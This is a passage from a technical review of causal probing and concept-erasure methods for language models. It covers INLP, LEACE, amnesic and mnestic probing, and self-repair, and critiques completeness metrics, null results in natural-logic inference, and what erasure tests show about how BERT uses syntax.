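Here h∥ is the concept part and h⊥ is the remainder. The test then measures how much h⊥ reveals about the concept value of the model's next word. In the example with "walk" and "go", remainders that encode "walk" and remainders that encode "go" now appear with singular and plural parts in the same proportions, so the 0.88 bits of misleading information disappear. Deleting only the number dimension then counts as perfect erasure, and the verb's identity can stay.

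The measure uses the model's own next-word probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate probe. Guerner and colleagues also check that the concept part contains all the information about the concept and nothing more, and that the remainder keeps everything else. A drawback is that the model would never produce the recombined representations from real text.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

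Canby and colleagues test interventions with validation probes, which are separate from the probes used to make the edit. In their verb-agreement sentences, such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the target property is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". A good intervention should not change the grammatical number of "keys", the noun that comes just before the verb but isn't its subject.

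In Canby and colleagues' data, the grammatical number of the subject correlates with that of the nearby noun. Among sentences that contain such a noun, it is singular in about 86% of those with singular subjects and about 71% of those with plural subjects. Canby and colleagues left this correlation in the data used to fit the interventions, as it would be in practice, but resampled the data for the validation probes so that the two properties were independent. They used 40% of the sentences for the validation probes, another 40% for the interventions, and the remaining 20% as the test set. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject's number and 88.4% for the nearby noun's.

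Completeness compares the validation probe's output after the edit, P̂, with the ideal output, P*. The comparison uses the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an intervention that changes the value, the ideal output is 100% for the new value, and

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

For erasure, the ideal output gives every value the same probability. With k values, the distance from this even split can't exceed 1 − 1/k, so the formula rescales it:

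$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

If a validation probe still gives a word an 85% chance of being singular after erasure, the distance from an even split is 0.35, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3.

Selectivity uses the validation probe for the property that should not change, and compares its output before the edit, P, with its output afterwards:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P), \qquad m = \max\left(1 - \min P,\; \max P\right)$$

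Dividing by m, the largest possible distance from P, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the probe gave "keys" a 90% chance of being plural before the edit and 70% after it, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.9 and selectivity is about 0.78.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two averages over the test set, 2CS/(C + S), so it is low if either average is low. An intervention that changes nothing would have perfect selectivity but a reliability near zero.

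The study compared six methods. INLP and R-LACE erase the subject's grammatical number. AlterRep changes it, using the same linear classifiers as INLP. Three gradient-based methods also change it, but with a nonlinear probe. They shift the representation in whatever direction makes the probe predict the new value, with a limit on how far any entry can move. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several search methods. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the setting that made it most reliable.

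| Method | Effect on number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes it, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes it, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | changes it, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | changes it, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

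The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and R-LACE ranked last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues concluded that erasure is much less reliable than changing a property's value and may not be effective for causal probing. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between AlterRep and INLP, which share classifiers and differ mainly in how they use them.

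### How far the comparison counts against erasure

The low completeness scores for erasure may be partly due to how completeness is measured. The validation probes were trained only on natural representations, in which every subject is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that erased representations may be so unlike this training data that the probes give unreliable results. They regard this problem as inherent to erasure, not specific to INLP or R-LACE.

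An even split is also a debatable ideal. A probe that gave the same prediction for every erased word could no longer distinguish singular words from plural ones, but its completeness would be 1 only if that prediction were 50%. In the test set, 69.8% of subjects are singular, and the validation probes' training data kept the natural proportions. If a probe predicted "69.8% singular" for every word, its completeness would be only 0.60.

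Completeness could be even lower. Suppose singular subjects are at 1 along some direction, plural ones are at −1, and the validation probe's output is σ(5x). An eraser that moved every word to the overall average, 0.396, would remove all the information about number along that direction. But the probe would give each word an 88% chance of being singular, so completeness would be 0.24, lower than either score in the table. INLP and R-LACE move words to 0 along the directions they remove, and a validation probe may not be undecided there either.

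Canby and colleagues defend the even split by arguing that the rest of BERT is frozen too and cannot learn the proportions after an edit. That is a good reason not to expect the probe to answer 69.8%, but not a reason to expect 50%. For erasure, a better measure of completeness would be how much the validation probe's output still varies with the true number.

The validation probes were nonlinear, while INLP and R-LACE remove only linear information. With linear validation probes, both erasers had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the ranking of the methods in each layer stayed the same.

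The study tested neither LEACE nor mean projection, the two erasers that did best in the re-run of amnesic probing. Guerner and colleagues applied LEACE to verb number in language models. They found that a single direction contained much of the information about number, and that removing it left other information relatively intact. This is encouraging for selectivity, but they used a different measure, so the result doesn't show how LEACE would do with validation probes. Its completeness might also be low on that test, because the probes would still be trained on natural vectors and applied to erased ones.

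Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable interventions tended to reduce BERT's accuracy on the verb task more, which they took as support for their measure. Part of this pattern follows from the kind of intervention. Swapping singular and plural should reverse the choices of a model that relies on number, while erasing number should only make it guess. AlterRep, which makes this swap, reduced accuracy from 98.62% to nearly zero at most settings. This is hard to explain as general damage, which would push accuracy towards 50%, so a reversal is much better evidence than a drop that the model uses number.

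Deleting a property and replacing it can also have different effects when researchers edit the text itself. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if an experimenter deletes a patient's race from a medical question, a language model may still infer it from the patient's name. If the experimenter replaces the race with a different one, the model may simply use the stated race.

Changing a property's value still doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 was lower than INLP's, so flipping the number of "boy" also disturbed what the probe could read about "keys". A change in the verb could in principle come from either noun. The selectivity scores also cover only this one other property, which is absent from about 83% of the sentences. They don't measure effects on position, tense or topic.

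Researchers can also test selectivity on the model's behaviour, without validation probes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how language models track the contents of boxes when an instruction removes an object. The researchers trained a probe for a signal that marks an object as removed, then projected out the probe's directions one layer at a time. They counted the edit as a success only if the model named the removed object again and still named the other objects in the box. The edit worked at the word for the object but not at the word for the box.

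*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds a comparison with edits to the wrong target, in networks that predict how an environment will change. In amnesic probing, the equivalent check would be that erasing word position does less damage than erasing grammatical role. Since the two correlate, each erasure would remove part of the other property. The comparison would still give the right answer in the toy case, because erasing position with LEACE sets x₂ to 0 and leaves the model at chance on every word, while erasing role only lowers its confidence on most of them.

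## When erasure changes nothing

The random-direction and restoration controls guard against reading too much into a drop in performance. An unchanged score can also be misread. Elazar and colleagues take it to mean that the model doesn't use the property. This inference is hard to check on word prediction, because nobody knows exactly how BERT should use part of speech. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* checks it on a task whose correct answer depends, by construction, on two known features.

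### A task with known ingredients

The task is a fragment of natural language inference called natural logic. The premise and hypothesis are the same sentence except for one noun phrase, as in "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" and "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast". Whether the premise implies the hypothesis depends on how the two terms are related and on the monotonicity of the rest of the sentence, called the context. In an upward context, a sentence with a narrower term implies the same sentence with a broader one, so "I ate raspberries" implies "I ate fruit". A downward context, such as one with "not any", reverses the direction.

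*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) builds a dataset, NLI-XY, by inserting pairs of terms into contexts. The table gives the correct answer for each combination and the number of examples in the test set.

| Context | Hypothesis has the broader term | Hypothesis has the narrower term | Terms unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | entailment (1,103) | no entailment (1,103) | no entailment (502) |
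| Downward | no entailment (1,066) | entailment (1,066) | no entailment (516) |

Entailment is the correct answer for 40.5% of the examples, so a model that always answered "no entailment" would score 59.5%.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* ran INLP on the last layer's output vector for a special marker at the start of the input. The classification head, the final few steps that produce an answer, receives only this vector. The researchers erased four sets of labels, one set at a time: the relation between the terms, the monotonicity of the context, the six combinations of the two, and the correct answer. Erasing the correct answer was a sanity check, because a model can hardly answer correctly without any information about it.

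They tested three versions of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, and two versions of BERT. All five had been trained on natural language inference, and three of them had also been trained on HELP, a dataset designed to balance upward and downward contexts. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on NLI-XY, in points, after each erasure.

| Model | Intact accuracy (%) | Relation erased | Monotonicity erased | Combinations erased | Answer erased |
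|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-mnli-help | 79.79 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning | 80.04 to 80.19 | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| roberta-large-mnli | 57.22 to 57.37 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| bert-base-uncased-snli-help | 45.52 to 45.95 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
| bert-base-uncased-snli | 48.99 to 50.73 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

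In the first model, the erasures lowered probe accuracy by 37 to 46 points but lowered the model's own accuracy by at most 1.57 points. The one large drop was in the second model, where erasing the answer cut accuracy from 80.19% to 63.66%, not far above the 59.5% that a constant answer would score. The researchers conclude that an unchanged score after erasure is not good evidence that a model ignores a property.

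The other three models are less informative because they scored below 59.5% before erasure. In both BERT models, a probe for the correct answer also scored under 50% before erasure. There was nothing readable to erase, so the zeros in the last column mean little. Erasing the combinations raised one BERT model's accuracy to 59.44%, almost exactly what it would score by answering "no entailment" every time.

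Erasing the relation raised roberta-large-mnli's accuracy by 8.99 points, so at least that share of its answers changed. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI without HELP tend to treat every context as upward, so their answers depend only on the relation between the terms. That rule would score 60.2% on the test set, close to the model's own score. The gain therefore suggests that the model was using the relation, though badly, which a test that looks only for drops in accuracy would miss.

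### What the classification head still needs

Erasing monotonicity after the last layer tests only whether the classification head depends on it. By then, the earlier layers may have combined the two features into an answer. In the first model, a linear probe predicted the correct answer from the final vector with 78.05% accuracy, almost as high as the model's own.

Removing monotonicity need not change an answer the model has already computed, because monotonicity and the correct answer are almost statistically unrelated. Entailment is the correct label for 40.7% of the upward examples and 40.3% of the downward ones. The unchanged accuracy is what we would expect if the model used monotonicity only in its earlier layers.

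The relation between the terms is a harder case. Unrelated terms never give entailment, so erasing the relation should also remove some information about the answer. No such argument can explain why erasing the answer itself did not hurt the first model.

### Checking the proposed explanation

Amnesic Probing suggests that erasure removed too little. The properties it tests have only two to six classes, so INLP deleted few directions from a large representation, and the remaining directions may have held the same information.

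If the head is linear, the number of directions and redundancy aren't enough to explain the result. A linear head that chooses between two answers computes a weighted sum of the vector and compares it with a threshold, so it is a linear probe with fixed weights. On the same vectors and labels, it can't be more accurate than the best linear probe. If the answer were stored in ten directions, INLP would have to remove all ten before its probes failed, and the head would then fail too. But after the answer was erased in the first model, the probe scored 40.56% and the model 78.22%.

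The paper describes the final classification layer as linear and sets aside nonlinear information for that reason. But the code published by Hugging Face, the company whose software library distributes these models, gives RoBERTa a nonlinear head:

$$\text{scores} = V \tanh(U h + a) + b$$

Here h is the vector that the researchers edited, U and V are tables of weights, and a and b are lists of constants. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Only the last step, multiplying by V, is linear, and it comes after the edit.

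This nonlinearity matters for natural logic in particular. Write m = 1 for an upward context and −1 for a downward one, and r = 1 if the hypothesis has the broader term and −1 if it has the narrower one. Leaving aside unrelated terms, entailment is correct exactly when m = r. The entailment examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so an eraser that equalises the averages for the two answers leaves m and r untouched. A head with a tanh step can then rebuild the answer from

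$$\tanh(m + r + 1) - \tanh(m + r - 1)$$

which is about 0.23 for entailment and 1.52 otherwise. The first model's final vector did contain both ingredients, since probes could read monotonicity with 87.65% accuracy and the relation with 80.58%.

The example does not explain the result for the six combinations, because completely erasing them would also remove m and r. The head would then have to rely on some other nonlinear trace, such as a difference in how widely each group is spread.

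The erasure may also have been incomplete. The probes and the model seem to have used the same labels, since the paper describes the erased label as the task's correct answer and both accuracies come from NLI-XY. The probe's accuracy after erasure was 40.56%, and 40.5% of the examples are entailments, so the probe was probably answering "entailment" almost every time. Always giving the other answer would have scored 59.5%. A probe that does worse than that may have a badly placed threshold, so its failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

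The evidence of incomplete erasure is stronger for the second model. The six combinations determine the correct answer, so completely erasing them would also erase the answer. But erasing the combinations lowered that model's score by only 1.67 points, while erasing the answer alone lowered it by 16.53. The probe for the combinations ended at 8.08%, well below the 20.6% it could have scored on the test set by always predicting the most common combination, so INLP had probably stopped too early.

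The number of directions removed therefore seems to be the weakest explanation. The part-of-speech results for BERT support this, since mean projection removed only 45 of 768 directions and cut unmasked word accuracy from 94% to 65%.

When erasure changes nothing, two quick checks could help tell whether the head is nonlinear or the erasure was incomplete. Comparing the average erased vector for each answer would show whether linear erasure had succeeded, without relying on a probe's threshold. Training a probe with the same architecture as the head, including the tanh step, would then show whether the erased vectors still encoded the answer nonlinearly.

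The same problem can arise in word prediction. In Hugging Face's code, RoBERTa's word-prediction head also applies a linear layer, a nonlinear step and a normalisation before the final weight matrix. Linear erasure is therefore followed by a purely linear computation only if the experimenter applies it after those steps, immediately before the word scores are computed.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

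*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* proposes a variant called mnestic probing, which keeps only what the probes found and removes everything else. If P is the projection that INLP builds to erase a property, the two interventions are

$$x_{\text{amnesic}} = P x, \qquad x_{\text{mnestic}} = (I - P)\, x$$

After each round of INLP, the researchers kept only the directions found so far, passed the resulting representation to the classification head and recorded its accuracy. Few directions are kept in the early rounds, so accuracy starts very low and any useful direction can visibly raise it.

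Keeping the directions for the correct answer or for the six combinations raised accuracy sharply from the start, much faster than adding random directions did. The directions for the relation were nearly as effective. With the directions for monotonicity, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random ones, and the researchers do not claim that the head uses monotonicity. This is consistent with the earlier layers having already used it to work out the answer.

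The random controls varied widely. With as few as three random directions kept, accuracy could match the intact model's or fall far below it. A linear head with one dominant direction shows how this could happen. Suppose the answer is stored as +1 or −1 along a direction v, and the head takes the component along v and adds a small constant b. If an experimenter keeps only a random direction whose cosine with v is c, the head's score becomes

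$$\pm c^2 + b$$

RoBERTa-large's representations have 1,024 numbers, and at that size c² averages about 0.001. The head keeps every answer if b is smaller than c² in absolute value, because only the sign matters, and gives every example the same answer if b is larger. Small differences between random directions can therefore determine whether the answers are perfect or constant. Real vectors also vary in other ways, so this is at best part of the explanation.

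The researchers point out that with such a spread, a single random draw could make a useful property look useless. They recommend comparing with several random subspaces of the same size. They also propose checking whether the random directions whose removal does the most damage overlap with those the probes selected, which would explain the damage.

Mnestic probing tests whether a set of directions is sufficient for the task, while amnesic probing tests whether it is necessary. In the first model, the answer's directions were enough to raise accuracy sharply, but removing them did little harm. These results suggest that the head could get the answer from more than one place, which supports the researchers' idea of redundancy. Mnestic results still need a comparison, because accuracy will always return to its original level once enough directions are restored. The kept directions may also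 carry correlated properties, as the removed ones do in amnesic probing.

### Later layers can rebuild the property

When an experimenter erases a property in the middle of a network, the remaining layers may recover it. Elazar and colleagues measured this in BERT by erasing a property at one layer, running the rest of the network and training a new probe at every later layer.

For coarse part of speech in the unmasked setting, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 5.72 to 12.69 points compared with ordinary probing of the same layers. Erasure in the second part of the network lowered them by 16.57 to 46.39 points. The pattern reversed in the masked setting, where later probes scored only 32.7% to 42.1% after erasure at the second layer, against a majority baseline of 31.76%.

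The recovery in the unmasked setting probably happens because the word itself remains in the input. INLP removes the part-of-speech information that a linear probe can read, but the vector still identifies the word well enough for later layers to derive its part of speech again. When the word is masked, BERT has to infer part of speech from the surrounding words, and early erasure removes information it would use to do so. This doesn't explain why upper layers recover better in the masked setting, and Elazar and colleagues leave the differences between layers for further research.

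Later layers can rebuild a property from the nonlinear traces that linear erasure leaves, or from the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues erased the property from the vectors of ordinary words but not from those of BERT's special markers, which later layers also use. In a few cases, a later probe scored higher after the erasure than before.

An unchanged score after early erasure may mean only that the model doesn't need the copy of the property at that layer. Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing is a stricter test because it fits a new eraser at every layer, so it also removes any linear copy of the property that later layers rebuild.

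Erasing at the wrong position causes a similar problem. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", if an experimenter erased grammatical number from the vector at the blank in an early layer, BERT could still copy it from "boy". In natural logic, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues probed for monotonicity and the relation in the vectors of the two inserted terms, but the erasure study edited only the marker at the start. Editing the marker was the right choice for testing the head, but testing whether the whole model uses these features would also require erasing them from the terms before the information reaches the marker.

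### Other components can compensate

A model can also compensate for an erasure without rebuilding the property. Researchers who switch off parts of a language model have found that other parts often change their behaviour and reduce the damage, an effect called self-repair.

The first known example came from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Three attention heads, parts of a layer that move information between words, copy the name to the output. When researchers removed these "name mover" heads, other heads in later layers made up for part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of this repair to two heads that normally lower the copied name's score, and lower it less once the name movers are gone.

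McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a whole attention layer caused another layer to compensate. They were surprised to find this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in that score. Self-repair is the gap between the actual change and the change in the direct effect:

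$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across several families of models, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda identified two of the mechanisms behind self-repair.

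1. Normalisation. Before computing the word scores, the model divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the factor shrinks by about 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, and the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.
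2. Anti-erasure. A later part of the network may partly cancel an earlier one. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They suggest that part of the rest occurs because many heads can do the same job. An early head does the job and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. They found evidence both for and against this explanation, and the evidence against it includes heads that don't seem to benefit from self-repair at all.

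These studies remove the outputs of components rather than properties, so they don't show how often self-repair hides the effect of erasing a property. The mechanisms should still apply to erasing properties. An eraser that shortens a representation also triggers the normalisation effect, and setting components to zero shortens it more than replacing them with an average. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding replacement with zeros, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the experiment. Since repair was usually partial, it is more likely to shrink a large effect than to hide one completely.

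*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies a related ability, how language models recover from corrupted inputs. To test whether recovery depends on particular attention heads, the researchers take one layer at a time, make some or all of its eight heads attend equally to all the words so far, and measure the model's accuracy on corrupted text. Amnesic probing could borrow this design by erasing a property and then disabling heads in a later layer. If disabling them does little harm to the intact model but a lot to the model with the property erased, those heads were probably compensating for the erasure.

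### What a null result needs

A null result means little unless the test could have produced a positive one. The simplest positive control is to erase something the model must be using, as *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* did with the correct answer. This control failed in roberta-large-mnli-help, whose score did not change, so that model's other unchanged scores are not evidence about whether it uses monotonicity or the relation.

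Changing the input provides a second positive control. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, sampled 400 examples from NLI-XY and replaced the context of each with others of the opposite monotonicity, keeping the two terms fixed, so that the correct answer changed. They then calculated the share of examples in which the model's answer changed:

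$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i']$$

In this formula, y and y′ are the model's answers before and after the swap, and the indicator is 1 when the answers differ. The ideal value is 1. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in contexts with the same monotonicity, for which the ideal value is 0. They found that models with similar benchmark scores could behave very differently, and that some favoured upward contexts and ignored negation.

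If the two shares are about equal for a model, its answers don't depend on monotonicity, and an unchanged score after erasure is believable. If the first share is much larger, the model is using monotonicity or something closely tied to it, and the erasure must have missed the copy the model uses.

The check on an erasure has to match what comes after the eraser. An eraser just before the head needs a probe with the same shape as the head, and an eraser in a middle layer needs new probes at each later layer. A probe that scores well below the majority baseline should count as a failed check.

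The property must also be erased at several layers and positions, both separately and together. If a model holds two usable copies of a property, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would ruin its performance. Erasing phrase boundaries after BERT's last layer had almost no effect on word prediction, but this kind of test would be needed before concluding that BERT does not use them.

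An experimenter should report how many answers changed as well as the net change in accuracy, since gains and losses can cancel out. They should also report the smallest effect the experiment could detect. With 5,356 examples and an accuracy of about 80%, sampling error is about half a point, so results on NLI-XY can't rule out an effect of that size.

The strongest null result in the natural-logic study is for monotonicity in roberta-large-mnli-double-finetuning. Erasing the answer lowered that model's accuracy by 16.53 points, so the test could detect a loss of accuracy there. Erasing monotonicity lowered the probe's accuracy from 89.79% to 46.51% but did not change the model's accuracy at all. At most, this supports the claim that the classification head doesn't need monotonicity to be linearly readable from one vector after the last layer.

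## What erasure tests have found about syntax

Erasing coarse part of speech from masked BERT lowers average word accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, but the effect differs greatly between kinds of words. Elazar and colleagues grouped the hidden words by their true part of speech and measured accuracy for each group.

### Function words suffer most

| Word class | Drop after erasure (points) | Intact accuracy (%) | Part of speech erased (%) | Random directions removed (%) |
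|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 77.66 | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Conjunction | 73.73 | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Determiner | 65.66 | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Pronoun | 37.06 | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 |
| Preposition | 35.93 | 73.80 | 37.86 | 72.21 |
| Punctuation | 33.68 | 80.71 | 47.03 | 81.02 |
| Adverb | 16.14 | 39.84 | 23.71 | 34.11 |
| Adjective | 11.85 | 46.41 | 34.56 | 42.63 |
| Verb | 11.73 | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
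| Noun | 8.65 | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |
| Numeral | 6.91 | 40.32 | 33.41 | 40.19 |

Function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, lose the most accuracy after erasure. They include determiners such as "the", conjunctions such as "and", and particles such as the "to" in "to go". BERT predicts these words well to begin with, so they have more accuracy to lose, but they also lose a larger share of it. Conjunctions lose 95% of their original accuracy, while nouns lose 20%. Removing random directions lowers accuracy on nouns by about 4 percentage points, nearly half of their drop after erasure, so that part may be general damage.

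After the erasure, BERT often puts content words where function words belong. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". They also ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT predicted a noun or a verb in 200 of these places before the erasure and in 3,982 afterwards.

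Elazar and colleagues point out that function words belong to small, closed classes. If "the" makes up 60% of the determiners in a text, a model that knows only that a hidden word is a determiner can guess "the" and be right 60% of the time. If it knows only that the word is a noun, it has tens of thousands of candidates and will almost always be wrong. Part of speech therefore provides most of the information needed to predict a determiner, while predicting a noun depends mainly on meaning.

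The small size of these classes also makes the result harder to interpret. If "the" and "a" account for nearly all determiners, the difference between determiners and other words is mostly the difference between these two words and the rest, so an eraser can't remove the category without removing the words. Erasure would hurt BERT about as much if it had no general notion of a determiner and simply recognised "the" and "a" one by one.

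Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the analysis by word class with all three erasers. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Word class | Smallest number of words that fits the percentages | Drop, INLP | Drop, mean projection | Drop, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 34 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
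| Particle | 9 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Punctuation | 47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 |
| Preposition | 23 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Adverb | 11 | 18.18 | 0.00 | 18.18 |
| Noun | 117 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verb | 52 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mean projection and LEACE still make the model much worse at predicting determiners and conjunctions but hardly affect its prediction of nouns and verbs. The second column is calculated from the percentages. Values such as 80, 60 and 50 suggest very small groups, and the smallest counts that fit add up to about 330 words, out of a test set of 47,095. With those counts, the intact model's overall accuracy is about 57%, which matches masked BERT (56.98%) rather than unmasked BERT (94.12%).

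The figures for pronouns and conjunctions therefore mean very little. The determiner result is more reliable. BERT got 30 of 34 determiners right before the erasure and 7 of 34 after either mean projection or LEACE. Across the whole sample, the net loss was 34 correct answers under mean projection and 27 under LEACE, and determiners account for 23 in each case. With the more precise erasers, most of the effect of part of speech on masked BERT seems to come from determiners, a small class.

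The two studies got different results for particles, which lost 77.66 points in the original and none under mean projection or LEACE. If the true loss were as large as in the original, there would be almost no chance that all nine particles in the second study were unaffected. INLP's extra directions probably caused much of the original loss, although nine words from a few sentences are a poor sample of particles in general.

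Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time, such as determiners against everything else, using 60 rounds of INLP for each label, and measured accuracy over all words. Erasing the determiner distinction lowered accuracy by 5.94 points, punctuation by 3.86, prepositions by 3.58 and conjunctions by 2.69. The drops for verbs (1.38), nouns (1.19) and adjectives (1.03) were little more than the drop of up to 0.92 from removing random directions. The drop for particles was only 1.72 points here, probably because particles are rare and this measure counts every word equally.

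### Phrase boundaries

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but BERT does not seem to need. Probes detect the start and end of a phrase with 83% to 85% accuracy in the unmasked setting. Erasing either one after the last layer raised word accuracy, by 0.21 and 0.32 points, while removing random directions lowered it slightly.

The result is less clear in the masked setting. Probes do equally well there (85.53% and 83.21%), but erasure lowers word accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89% for phrase starts and 56.19% for phrase ends. Accuracy after random removal is 57.46% and 57.27%, so erasing the property lowers accuracy by 0.57 and 1.08 points more than the control does. These effects are small, but the masked setting is closer to BERT's training.

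Erasing at earlier layers also suggests that the model uses phrase boundaries at some point. In masked BERT, phrase starts matter most at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. Ravfogel and colleagues flipped the representation of relative-clause boundaries instead of erasing it. They found that every layer of their BERT models encoded the boundaries, but only the middle layers used them as English grammar requires. The two studies used different methods and tested different kinds of boundary, so their agreement on the middle layers makes it more likely that the null result after layer 12 came from erasing the boundaries after the model had already used them.

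### Probe accuracy and importance across six properties

The unmasked data behind the missing correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure are short enough to show in full.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Points above majority baseline | Directions removed | Drop in word accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 64.56 | 738 | 87.07 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 76.28 | 585 | 81.81 |
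| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 60.58 | 264 | 32.20 |
| Named-entity label | 93.53 | 7.44 | 133 | 10.86 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 25.87 | 36 | −0.21 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 24.58 | 22 | −0.32 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop is about −0.09 (p = 0.871). With only six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or near zero.

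The result also depends on how the probe is scored. Named-entity labels have the highest probe accuracy, but almost all of it comes from the most common label. If we instead rank the properties by points above the baseline, the correlation rises to 0.77 (p of about 0.10), which is also not significant but points the other way.

The last column is also not a good measure of importance. The drops have a rank correlation of 1 with the number of directions that INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and decline to say that one property matters more than another. The results for these six properties therefore can't show whether probe scores track importance. Phrase boundaries are still a useful counterexample to the idea that if a probe can read information at a layer, the model must be using it there.

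### Which layers matter

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues proposed an influential "pipeline" account of BERT, in which its layers repeat the steps of older language-processing software, with early layers handling part of speech and later ones handling more complex properties, such as named entities. They based this on the layers at which probes could most easily extract each property.

Elazar and colleagues erased each property at one layer, ran the rest of BERT, and compared its word-prediction accuracy with the accuracy after removing random directions at the same layer. In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 40.99 points. This contradicts the pipeline account, which places part of speech early. Erasing named entities also lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 31.09 points, which fits the account.

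In the masked setting, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes predicted it accurately only towards the last layers. Named entities mattered most at layer 4. In the unmasked setting, probes predicted part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so a high probe score doesn't single out layer 11.

The *LEACE* paper repeated the unmasked experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. Erasing the tags with LEACE changed BERT's accuracy only mildly up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions while the random control removed only 18, so that peak may reflect general damage rather than the loss of part-of-speech information. In the original study, where the random control removed as many directions as INLP, INLP also did the most damage at layer 11.

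The peak at layer 11 is therefore a fairly solid result, but BERT may not work out part of speech there. When the word is visible, later layers can derive its part of speech again after an early erasure, but an erasure at layer 11 leaves almost no layers to do so. The late peak may mark the point after which BERT can't repair the damage. If so, it doesn't refute the pipeline account, which concerns where information first becomes easy to read. Tenney and colleagues also studied a larger BERT with 24 layers.

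### Grammatical number: a task that requires the property

Word prediction uses so many kinds of knowledge that we can't know in advance how much a syntactic property should matter. Lasri and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the verb-agreement task, which a model can solve only with information about number. They also required a model that does the task well, and BERT nearly always gets it right.

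Under these conditions, BERT must be using grammatical number, so if erasure has no effect, the eraser must have missed the information that BERT relies on. Lasri and colleagues use the term "functional encoding" for the directions that BERT relies on and "spurious encoding" for directions that only a probe uses.

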